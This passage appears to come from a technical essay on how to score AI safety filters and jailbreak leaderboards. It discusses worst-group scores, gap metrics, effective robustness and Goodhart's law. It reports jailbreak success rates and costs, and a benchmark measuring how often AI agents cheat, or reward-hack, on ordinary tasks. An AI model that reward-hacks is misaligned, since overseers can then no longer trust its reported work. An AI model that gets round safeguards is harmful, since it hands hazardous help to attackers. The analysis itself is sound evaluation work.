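A mean over attack families lets strong results on most of them make up for a failure on one. Filters A and B in the invented example both average 70% over the four new families, although A misses three quarters of the attacks in Family 4. A worst-group score allows no such compensation, because it is the filter's lowest score on any group:

worst-group score = min(score on group 1, score on group 2, …, score on group m)

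With each family as a group, A scores 25%, B 62% and C 54%. B comes first, and A drops from a tie for first place to last.

### From a training objective to a test score

The metric is closely tied to a training method. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest:

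minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. That group's loss is therefore the worst result that a change in the mix of groups can produce. Similarly, the lowest detection rate on any attack family is the lowest overall rate that a change in mix can produce. If the rates on each of the four families stay the same, B will catch at least 62% of attacks whatever the mix, while A's rate could fall to 25%.

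Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets with known shortcuts. They built one, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the shortcut. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words such as "never" are the shortcut.

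| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO stopped early, average | Group DRO stopped early, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain from group DRO required early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. Without either, the networks classified nearly every training example correctly, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and group DRO could barely reduce it further. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. The weakness appeared only on test data, so a worst-group score has to come from examples held out of training.

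With early stopping on Waterbirds, ordinary training averaged 93.8% accuracy but scored only 6.7% on the worst group, while group DRO averaged 93.2% and scored 86.0% on the worst group. Ranking by average accuracy would put the ordinary model slightly ahead, even though it is far worse at classifying waterbirds on land.

Koh and Sagawa later built worst-group scoring into the WILDS benchmark. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, a model's score is its lowest accuracy over 16 groups, one for each pairing of eight identities a comment might mention with the two labels, toxic and not toxic. For product reviews, WILDS uses a milder version, the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

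Splitting groups by label matters a great deal for filters. Suppose 95% of the email-like inputs in a test are harmless and the rest are attacks. A filter that treats everything formatted like an email as harmless has 95% accuracy on this group. Splitting the group by label shows that the filter scores 100% on the harmless emails and 0% on the attacks in the group.

### When the lowest score is too pessimistic

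Sagawa and colleagues warn that a model trained to withstand too broad a set of shifts ends up guarding against implausible ones. They therefore consider only mixtures of known groups, but even this can be pessimistic. Whenever Family 4 makes up less than a quarter of all attacks and Families 1 to 3 share the rest equally, A catches more attacks than B. Yet B has the better worst-group score even if Family 4 is one attack in a thousand.

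This pessimism is reasonable for attacks because attackers choose what to send. Someone whose usual requests fail can switch to Family 4, and a rare family may become common soon after people learn that it works. Harmless users don't switch languages in response to the filter. For them, the case for a worst-group score rests on fairness, because a low average rate of false alarms doesn't help a group whose requests the filter keeps blocking.

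### The trade-off with false alarms

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. Worst-group accuracy rose with adjusted accuracy, which gives every group equal weight. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in satellite images, where accuracy in the worst region closely followed accuracy on familiar data. But on the datasets Yang and colleagues plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which they find alarming for uses such as diagnosis from chest X-rays.

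A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 requests in one language, 20 are harmful. A filter flags 12 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so it classifies 60% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones correctly. Its developer lowers the threshold, and the filter now flags 18 harmful requests and 98 harmless ones. It is now right on 90% of each group, so its worst-group accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%. But its precision has fallen from 55% to 16%, and it flags nearly ten times as many harmless requests.

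A worst-group detection rate, like any detection rate, should be reported with a false-positive rate, and the natural choice is the highest one across groups of harmless users. Obvious groups include speakers of each language and people whose work involves alarming words, such as nurses and security researchers. Harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks should also be a group, because specialised detectors often flagged them in tests by Waibl and colleagues.

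Yang and colleagues also found that gains in worst-group accuracy depend on the kind of shift. Averaged over the 12 datasets, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 66.2% when developers had no group labels. In a separate experiment, retraining only the final classifier on balanced data raised it by 8.1 points when the weakness came from a shortcut and by 11.9 points when it came from a rare class, but lowered it by 0.4 points when the test groups had attributes that never appeared in training. Raising a filter's accuracy on its weakest known group therefore may not improve its performance on a new attack family.

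### Why more groups lower the score

Every group score has some sampling error, and the lowest of many scores is usually one that chance has pushed down. Suppose a filter truly catches 80% of attacks in every group, and the test has 50 attacks per group. Each measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The expected lowest rate is about 71% with ten groups and about 67% with forty.

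For n attacks per group and a true rate p, a normal approximation gives

expected lowest score ≈ p − c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where c is about 1.54 for ten groups and 2.16 for forty. It comes to 71% and 68%, slightly high for forty groups because detection rates this close to 100% have a longer tail on the low side. The table gives expected scores for the same filter, along with the average of its lowest tenth of groups, a remedy discussed below.

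| Number of groups | Lowest score, 50 attacks per group | Average of worst tenth, 50 per group | Lowest score, 200 attacks per group | Average of worst tenth, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| 40 | 67% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| 400 | 62% | 70% | 71% | 75% |

When a leaderboard grows from ten groups to forty, filters will therefore appear to get worse, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

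Even within one edition, where every filter faces the same groups, the bias differs between filters. It is largest for filters that perform about equally well in every group, because an unlucky sample in any group can then set the worst-group score. The filter that catches 80% everywhere has an expected worst-group score of 67%. A filter that catches 99% in 39 groups and 72% in the fortieth has an expected score of 72%, even though its true worst-group rate is 8 points lower than the first filter's. The invented filters show a smaller version of this effect. With 50 attacks per family, A's expected score is its true 25%, B's is one or two points below 62%, and C's, whose four rates are close together, is about five points below 54%.

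### Ways to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is a minimum group size. At a true rate of 80%, a group needs 400 attacks to reduce the standard error to two percentage points. But a strict minimum removes small groups, which are often the rare languages and new attacks that the score was supposed to capture. An operator can write more prompts for these groups or merge closely related ones, and list the raw counts for any still too small to rank.

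A small group gives only a rough estimate of how well a filter works. If a filter catches 40 of 50 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 67% to 89%. With many groups, the operator also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the filter's true catch rate is 80% in every group, the chance that it catches 34 or fewer of 50 attacks is only 3% in any one group, but 71% in at least one of forty groups. To keep the overall chance of wrongly flagging any group below 5%, the operator could flag only groups in which the filter caught 30 or fewer.

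Ranking by the lower end of the interval supports a claim that no group does worse than a given rate, but it lowers a filter's score when a group is small. Ranking by the upper end supports a claim that at least one group does no better than a given rate. Sagawa and colleagues use the pessimistic version in training. They add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune, so that training gives more weight to small groups. They do this because small groups lose more accuracy on new data. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest.

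Shrinkage moves each group's score towards the filter's overall mean, and moves it further when the group's score is less certain:

adjusted score = mean + w × (group score − mean), with w = V / (V + s²)

V is the variance of the true rates across groups, which the operator has to estimate, and s is the standard error of the group's score. Suppose a filter averages 80% but catches only 34 of 50 attacks (68%) in one group. That group's adjusted score is 76% if the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups, and 70% if the standard deviation is 15 points. The method works well when groups differ by moderate amounts, but badly when one group is far worse than the rest. If a filter catches 95% of attacks in 39 groups and 25% in the fortieth, with 50 attacks in each, shrinkage raises the fortieth group's score to about 41%.

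The average over the worst tenth of groups hardly depends on how many groups there are, as the table shows. It is still below the true 80%, but by a roughly constant amount, so different editions are easier to compare. Like shrinkage, it can obscure a severe failure in one group. If the worst of forty groups scores 25% and the next three score 85%, the average is 70%, which is also the expected result for the filter that catches 80% everywhere. With only four families, the worst tenth is just the lowest one.

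An operator could also use half of the prompts to find the weakest group and publish that group's score on the other half. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over, so the filter with 80% everywhere would now have an expected score of 80%. The split halves the data for every group, and if the operator picks the wrong group from the first half, the published score will be too high. Of all these remedies, only writing more prompts adds information. If the budget doesn't allow that, I would expect readers to misunderstand the split least.

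### Wrong labels and missing groups

Two kinds of labelling error affect a worst-group score, in opposite directions. Errors in group membership usually raise the score and hide a weakness. Suppose a filter catches 20% of attacks in one language and 95% in all others, and a faulty language detector fills 30% of the weak group with prompts in other languages. The measured rate for that group is 42.5%, more than double the true rate.

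Errors in the harmful or harmless label can instead make a filter look weaker than it is. If a fifth of the "attacks" in one group are harmless, a perfect filter scores 80% there, and that becomes its headline score however well it does elsewhere. A worse filter that flags those harmless texts would rank above it. The lowest score tends to come from the group with the most bad labels, much as it tends to come from the group where chance lowered the score most. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of the apparent misses on one benchmark to labelling errors, so an operator should read the misses in each filter's lowest group before publishing.

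A group that nobody defined cannot lower the score. Without Family 4, the worst scores would be 80% for A, 70% for B and 56% for C, and A would be first. Searches such as OODSelect can find hidden subsets on which the better models do worse, but they don't reliably show what the examples have in common.

Defining more groups in advance helps only up to a point, because scores from small groups vary more by chance. If an operator divided each of BELLS-O's 11 kinds of harm evenly among five languages, each of the 55 groups would have 20 requests. A filter with a true catch rate of 80% in every group would then have an expected worst-group score of about 58%.

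Developers without group labels can instead use worst-class accuracy, which for a filter is the lower of its detection rate and the share of harmless inputs it lets through. Yang and colleagues used several criteria that don't require group labels to decide when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping at the best worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, compared with a choice made using the test groups themselves. Stopping at the best AUC lowered it by 8.4 points, and stopping at the best overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. Worst-class accuracy is thus useful for choosing a version of a model, though it doesn't show a buyer which users or attacks the model fails on.

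Group DRO still requires group labels, which Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) note as a limitation in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Their training method can use random subsets of the data instead of named groups, on the theory that some subsets will happen to resemble a real subpopulation. They report large improvements over earlier methods on tests that include Waterbirds and CelebA. Random subsets are much less useful for scoring. If a family of attacks that the safeguard handles poorly makes up 2% of the test, a random subset of 500 prompts will contain about ten of them, too few to change the subset's score much.

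### How two current leaderboards score

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the benchmark covered 20 models.

An average of 4% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in about 4% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. These cases call for different precautions. A very low average still limits how bad the worst scenario can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% means it cheated in at most 20% of the runs in any one scenario, since 25 × 0.8% = 20%.

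However, a worst-scenario score would be hard to support with the data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the 25 scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If a scenario had a single variant, one instance of cheating would put its score at 20%. Even the average is uncertain, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can look for weak spots.

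On its chemical and biological benchmarks, Gray Swan reports the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. This too is an average, and a persistent attacker gets more than one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on the chemical benchmark is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this only illustrates how far a per-attempt rate can be from the risk over a long campaign.

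FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, scores safeguards by their weak points in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It tests many attacks on each model in five domains of misuse, and counts an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. An attack that fails in four domains and works in the fifth therefore counts in full. The headline figure is the average cost of finding one such attack by random search.

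In tests from July 2026, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks met the criterion on Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58, and 18 did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $278. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 50 to 80 for Grok and about 11 to 28 for Gemini, so the order of the two models is fairly secure. Timm and colleagues also report that other ways of estimating cost change the amounts but not the ranking.

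*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, which is about $14,000. No successes in 1,000 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests also leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

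Cost per successful attack has an advantage over a plain minimum, which can only get worse as testers try more attacks. A longer search costs more but also finds more successful attacks, so the average cost doesn't necessarily rise or fall. But the lower bound for an unbroken model depends on how hard the testers searched. The headline figure is also not quite a worst-group score, because Grok 4.5's weakest domain had a cost of only $24.

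With the 75% threshold, a small difference in success rate can determine whether an attack counts. An attack that works on 76% of requests in a single domain counts in full, even though one that works on 74% in every domain doesn't count at all. A similar rule could count a family as a failure only if a filter missed more than 75% of its attacks. Filter A misses exactly 75% of the attacks in Family 4, so this rule would record no failure for A, but it would record one if A missed one more attack in that family.

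## Scoring by the gap between familiar and new data

A filter's average or lowest score on new attacks doesn't show how much of its performance on familiar attacks it has kept. A gap score measures that loss:

gap = score on familiar data − score on new data

The gap between a filter's scores on familiar and new data can help a buyer judge how far to discount the familiar-data results that developers often advertise. A large gap can also be a sign that a filter relies on shortcuts. But ranking filters by this gap can go badly wrong, as it does for the invented filters. Their score on new data is the mean over the four families.

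| Filter | Familiar data | New data | Gap | Gap as a share of the familiar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 29% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
| C | 60% | 57% | 3 points | 5% |

C ranks first by this measure, although B catches more attacks than C on familiar data and in every new family. Losing a point on familiar data shrinks the gap as much as gaining a point on new data, so a filter can have a small gap because it does poorly on both. A filter that flagged a random 1% of all inputs would catch 1% of attacks on both familiar and new data, have a gap of zero and rank above all three. Dividing the gap by the familiar score doesn't change the order.

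### Driving systems with little to lose

Real systems show the same problem. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures gaps for systems that drive a car in the CARLA simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA hazard and the other a changed version of it, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The score is the harmonic mean of progress along the route (with deductions for infractions) and the share of routes completed successfully. The gap is the percentage by which this score falls on the changed routes.

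| System | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 4.0 | 7.7% |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | 2.8 | 9.1% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 10.9 | 15.1% |
| TF++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 13.3 | 16.5% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | 7.3 | 17.6% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 18.7 | 23.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 21.6 | 25.0% |

Orion and TCP have the smallest relative losses, but Orion ranks fifth on the changed routes and TCP ranks last. TF++ has the best score on those routes but only the fourth-smallest relative loss. The mismatch is worse when losses are measured in points instead of percentages. Ranking by fewest points lost almost reverses the ranking on familiar routes, with only Orion and UniAD out of place.

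A program that drives well can also have a small drop in score. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based program that reads the simulator's internal data so that it could handle the new hazards. It scored 96.3 on familiar routes and 94.6 on changed ones.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* that a system can easily get a small loss by scoring poorly on both familiar and changed routes. In the later Fail2Drive leaderboard results they list, AlignDrive lost less than BridgeDrive (12.9% against 16.1%) but also scored lower on the changed routes (65.5 against 78.3).

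One safeguard for driving systems is a set of fixed traffic rules that overrides unsafe commands. Adding it to a system called TFv6 raised the score on changed routes from 74.8 to 80.6 and lowered the score on familiar routes from 91.7 to 89.4. The gap shrank by 8.1 points, but 2.3 of those points came from the lower score on familiar routes.

### AILuminate's Resilience Gap

In October 2025, MLCommons made a gap the headline metric of its draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it this way:

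Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate under jailbreak attack

The safe rate is the share of a chat system's responses that an automated evaluator judges free of hazardous content. The 1,200 plain prompts come from AILuminate's public practice set, and a program rewrites each one with every jailbreak tactic in the benchmark. Since the plain and rewritten prompts make the same requests, a difference in topic can't explain the gap between their safe rates. But the tactics are publicly known, and developers may have trained their systems on them. The Resilience Gap therefore measures the effect of an attack, whether or not the attack is new to the system.

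Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems with publicly available weights. The average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 points. Every system scored lower, and 35 dropped by one or two grades on a five-grade scale. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* identifies the systems only by number, so readers can't see which ones had small gaps.

The averages by hazard show how the metric could mislead. Sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rates, 59.3% on plain prompts and 52.9% under attack. The other eleven hazards had gaps of between 15 and 26 points. Hate had the largest, 25.7 points, but its safe rate under attack was the fourth highest, at 63.2%. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before they release a system. With a maximum of 10 points, the average system would pass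 only on sexual content.

The evaluator's mistakes also affect the gap. Goel and colleagues use one evaluator for both rates to keep the comparison fair. They checked it on 921 examples, which they had rewritten with the attack tactics. It passed 17.1% of the hazardous responses and failed 29.7% of the acceptable ones. With those error rates, a system whose true safe rate is s would have

measured safe rate = 0.703 × s + 0.171 × (1 − s) = 0.171 + 0.532 × s

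Unless the 921 examples were unrepresentative, the evaluator must fail fewer acceptable responses when the prompt is plain than when it contains an attack. If the error rates were the same in both cases, even a perfectly safe system would score 70.3% on plain prompts, yet the average system scored 79.9%. Equal error rates would also make the measured gap only about half the true one. With different rates, a perfectly safe system could score 80% on plain prompts and 70% under attack, a 10-point gap, without giving any hazardous responses. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator isn't accurate enough for a full release.

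They planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. MLCommons still presents the 39-system result on its page for the benchmark, without mentioning a later version.

### New prompts with a different mix of labels

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young argues that the primary metric for filters should be how well they generalise, not their overall accuracy. Young tested ten filters and reports the gap between published and newly written prompts for nine of them. The gap was largest for Qwen3Guard-8B, at 57.2 points, and smallest for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that the Granite model may be a better choice where new attacks are likely.

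A larger model from the same developer makes that advice doubtful. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B was right on 84.8% of published prompts and 46.9% of new ones, a gap of 37.9 points. The 5B model was right on 56.2% of published prompts and 49.7% of new ones. The difference between the two models on new prompts is well within sampling error.

Young's paper reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but the five sources it lists add up to 1,545. The harmful prompts sum correctly to 935, while the harmless ones sum to 610 instead of the stated 510. Young's breakdown of errors by category fits the figure of 510. It implies that the published set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. Harmless prompts would then make up 38% of the published set and only 7% of the new one.

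Accuracy covers both harmful and harmless prompts, and all ten filters are better at passing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones. Their accuracy therefore falls when harmless prompts become rarer, even if the attacks are no harder. The clearest case is the tenth filter, a community version of LlamaGuard, which caught 4.5% of harmful prompts and passed 99.4% of harmless ones. If those rates were the same on both sets, its accuracy would still fall 30 points, from 41% on the published prompts to 11% on the new ones.

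Young also reports each filter's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate the gap on harmful prompts alone. The only unknown is how many of the ten new harmless prompts each filter got right, so the last column shows the range of possible gaps, from none right to all ten.

| Filter | Published prompts | New prompts | Reported gap in points | Estimated gap on harmful prompts |
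|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 26 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
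| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 47 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

Correcting for the mix of labels leaves Qwen3Guard's drop in place but nearly eliminates LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap. LlamaGuard-3-8B catches roughly a fifth of harmful prompts, whether published or new. The correction therefore puts one of the weakest filters at the top of a ranking by smallest gap, alongside Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

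A gap also combines the sampling errors of two scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Qwen3Guard's 57.2-point gap has a standard error of 4.0 points, nearly all of it from the 145 new prompts, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the margin is 8.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself, so the data can't show that this filter lost any accuracy or that its gap is really smaller than LlamaGuard-3-1B's. These margins may be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the prompts were independent, and more than half of the new ones use either a business or a research framing.

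Some of the new prompts may also not be clearly harmful. Young gives "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" as an example of a prompt that gets past filters. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a filter that lets this question through has arguably made no mistake. Part of the gap may therefore come from a stricter definition of harm in the new set.

### Gaps below zero

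Some systems do better on the supposedly harder test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. For each of 15 proprietary models, they subtracted the success rate of single-turn attacks from that of multi-turn attacks. As with the other gaps, a positive number means the model did worse on the second test.

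| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Ranking the 15 models by smallest gap would put Nova Lite first, even though Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks in both tests.

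The negative gaps don't show that longer conversations make the Nova models safer. Conley and Chang used separate sets of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and deliberately included single-turn prompts with high success rates. The two sets may therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the number of turns.

Matching the items reduces this problem, but gaps can still be negative. One of five systems in AILuminate's separate test with images and text was safer under attack than without it. Goel and colleagues suggest that in such cases the system may have recognised the attack, or the rewritten prompt may have confused it.

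Conley and Chang use the gap to select models for manual review, not to rank them. They recommend reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction, which would apply to eight of the 15 models. This is a sensible use of the gap, provided that the rates themselves also have limits, because a model on which 60% of attacks succeeded in both tests would not trigger a review.

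### Effective robustness

The gap to expect from an ordinary model depends on its score on familiar data. On the line from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data should lose about 7 points and a model with 90% should lose about 9, though neither is unusually robust or fragile. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this:

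effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

The baseline function β predicts a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 ImageNet classifiers that had no special training for robustness. A model on the fitted line has an effective robustness of zero, and a positive value means that its OOD accuracy is higher than β predicts. Effective robustness also equals the expected gap between ID and OOD accuracy minus the actual gap.

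Suppose ordinary filters follow a line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.6 on the probit scale, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100. Filter A scores 98% on familiar data, which is 2.054 on the probit scale. The line gives 0.8 × 2.054 − 0.6 = 1.043, which converts back to 85.2%. Filter A catches only 70% of new attacks, so its effective robustness is about −15 points.

| Filter | Predicted on new data | Actual | Expected gap | Actual gap | Effective robustness |
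|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.2% | 70% | 12.8 | 28 | −15 |
| B | 66.5% | 70% | 23.5 | 20 | +4 |
| C | 34.6% | 57% | 25.4 | 3 | +22 |

The adjustment puts the filter that flags 1% of inputs at random behind both B and C. The baseline predicts that this filter will catch 0.7% of new attacks, so its effective robustness is only +0.3. But C still ranks first, even though it misses more attacks than A or B. Its score on familiar data is so low that the baseline predicts a detection rate of only 35% on new attacks, and C gets full credit for beating that prediction.

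Taori and colleagues point out that a change to a model can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both familiar and new data. They therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on new data with the change minus its accuracy on the same data without it. A useful change should improve both measures.

In their tests, effective robustness and relative robustness often gave conflicting results. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberate alterations to images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test for mistakes across similar video frames. For those built on ResNet-50, a common network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so standard training would have given better results on the new data. If filter C were a version of B with some robustness method added, its relative robustness would be −13 points. Leaderboard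 operators usually can't calculate relative robustness, because vendors rarely submit the unmodified version of a filter.

An effective robustness score also applies only to the shift on which it was measured. Taori and colleagues compared performance on artificially corrupted images with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set, and found a correlation of just 0.24. Similarly, a filter that beats its baseline on encoded attacks may fall below its baseline on role-play attacks.

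The choice of baseline also affects effective robustness. If the line for ordinary filters had an intercept of −0.3 instead of −0.6, B's effective robustness would fall from +4 to −7 points. Near the top of the scale, small errors in the familiar score matter too. If A had scored 99% on familiar data instead of 98%, the line with the −0.6 intercept would have predicted 89.6% on new data instead of 85.2%, lowering A's effective robustness by more than four points. Where familiar scores barely predict new ones, as with Fomin's probes, there is no sound baseline to subtract.

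### Models with different training data

A single baseline also assumes that the same test data are familiar to every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares classifiers trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the new data. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the familiar test set came from ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it came from YFCC.

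A model tends to score lower on a "familiar" test that doesn't match its own training data. The baseline then predicts a lower score on the new data too, which the model can exceed more easily.

This effect could explain filter C's lead. Suppose the leaderboard's familiar data resemble the training data for A and B but not for C, and C catches 90% of attacks from its own training sources. With that score as the baseline, C's gap would be 33 points instead of 3, and its effective robustness would be −9 instead of +22.

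Shi and colleagues' solution is to test every model on two familiar datasets, one for each source of training data, and to predict OOD accuracy from both scores:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ID accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(ID accuracy 2) + b

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale much as the probit does. The constants w₁, w₂ and b come from a regression across models. With ImageNet as the only familiar test, models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, averaged +5.96 points of effective robustness over four new datasets. Adding a second familiar test reduced that average to 0.00 and raised the R² of the fit from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of the ImageNet classes.

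Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used in the regression, so a better fit alone is weak evidence. But Shi and colleagues also applied the fitted equation to models they had left out of the regression. For one group of these models, trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. Much of the robustness that earlier studies credited to such models therefore probably came from the choice of familiar test.

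Commercial filters are harder to compare this way because the method requires full knowledge of each model's training data. For instance, outsiders can't tell how many of Young's published prompts Qwen3Guard saw in training. Young considers contamination a possible cause of Qwen3Guard's drop but says the study can't prove it.

### Using gaps for diagnosis

Gaps are most useful for showing why a system fails, especially when the familiar and new items differ in one known way. Fail2Drive's paired routes allow this kind of comparison. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at some construction sites and 0 after Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones, although it receives exact object positions from the simulator. TF++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign. The researchers conclude that the systems react to familiar markers instead of checking whether the road is clear. They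 limited this analysis to the four systems that scored above 70 on familiar routes, which excluded those that already drove badly there.

For the invented filters, the gap for each family is more informative than the average gap. Filter A's gaps are 8, 13, 18 and 73 points, so its developer should concentrate on Family 4. Filter B's gaps range from 14 to 28 points. Filter C's gaps are all 6 points or less, but it misses 40% of familiar attacks, so its developer needs to improve basic detection before working on distribution shift.

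Effective robustness suits a developer comparing versions of a filter trained on similar data who can also calculate relative robustness. Neither effective robustness nor the gap should be the only basis for ranking filters, since both put C ahead of B. A leaderboard that publishes either measure should also show the scores on familiar and new data, and rank filters by their scores on new data.

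## How a shift metric loses its meaning once labs aim at it

In the comparisons so far, we assumed that developers build their filters first and have them scored for the leaderboard afterwards. Once a high place on the leaderboard helps sell a filter, developers will choose and train filters to score well on the headline metric. Scores can then rise without any improvement against new attacks.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

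In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The last column of the table applies each one to a metric for distribution shift.

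| Variant | What breaks the link between metric and goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a noisy metric also selects for lucky noise | The filter with the best worst-group score, measured on small groups, is partly just lucky |
| Extremal | The link is different at extreme values of the metric | The smallest gaps belong to filters that catch very little |
| Causal | An intervention raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal | Training on a published family raises the "held-out" score but not detection of the next family |
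| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the metric | A developer weakens a filter on familiar attacks to raise its effective robustness |

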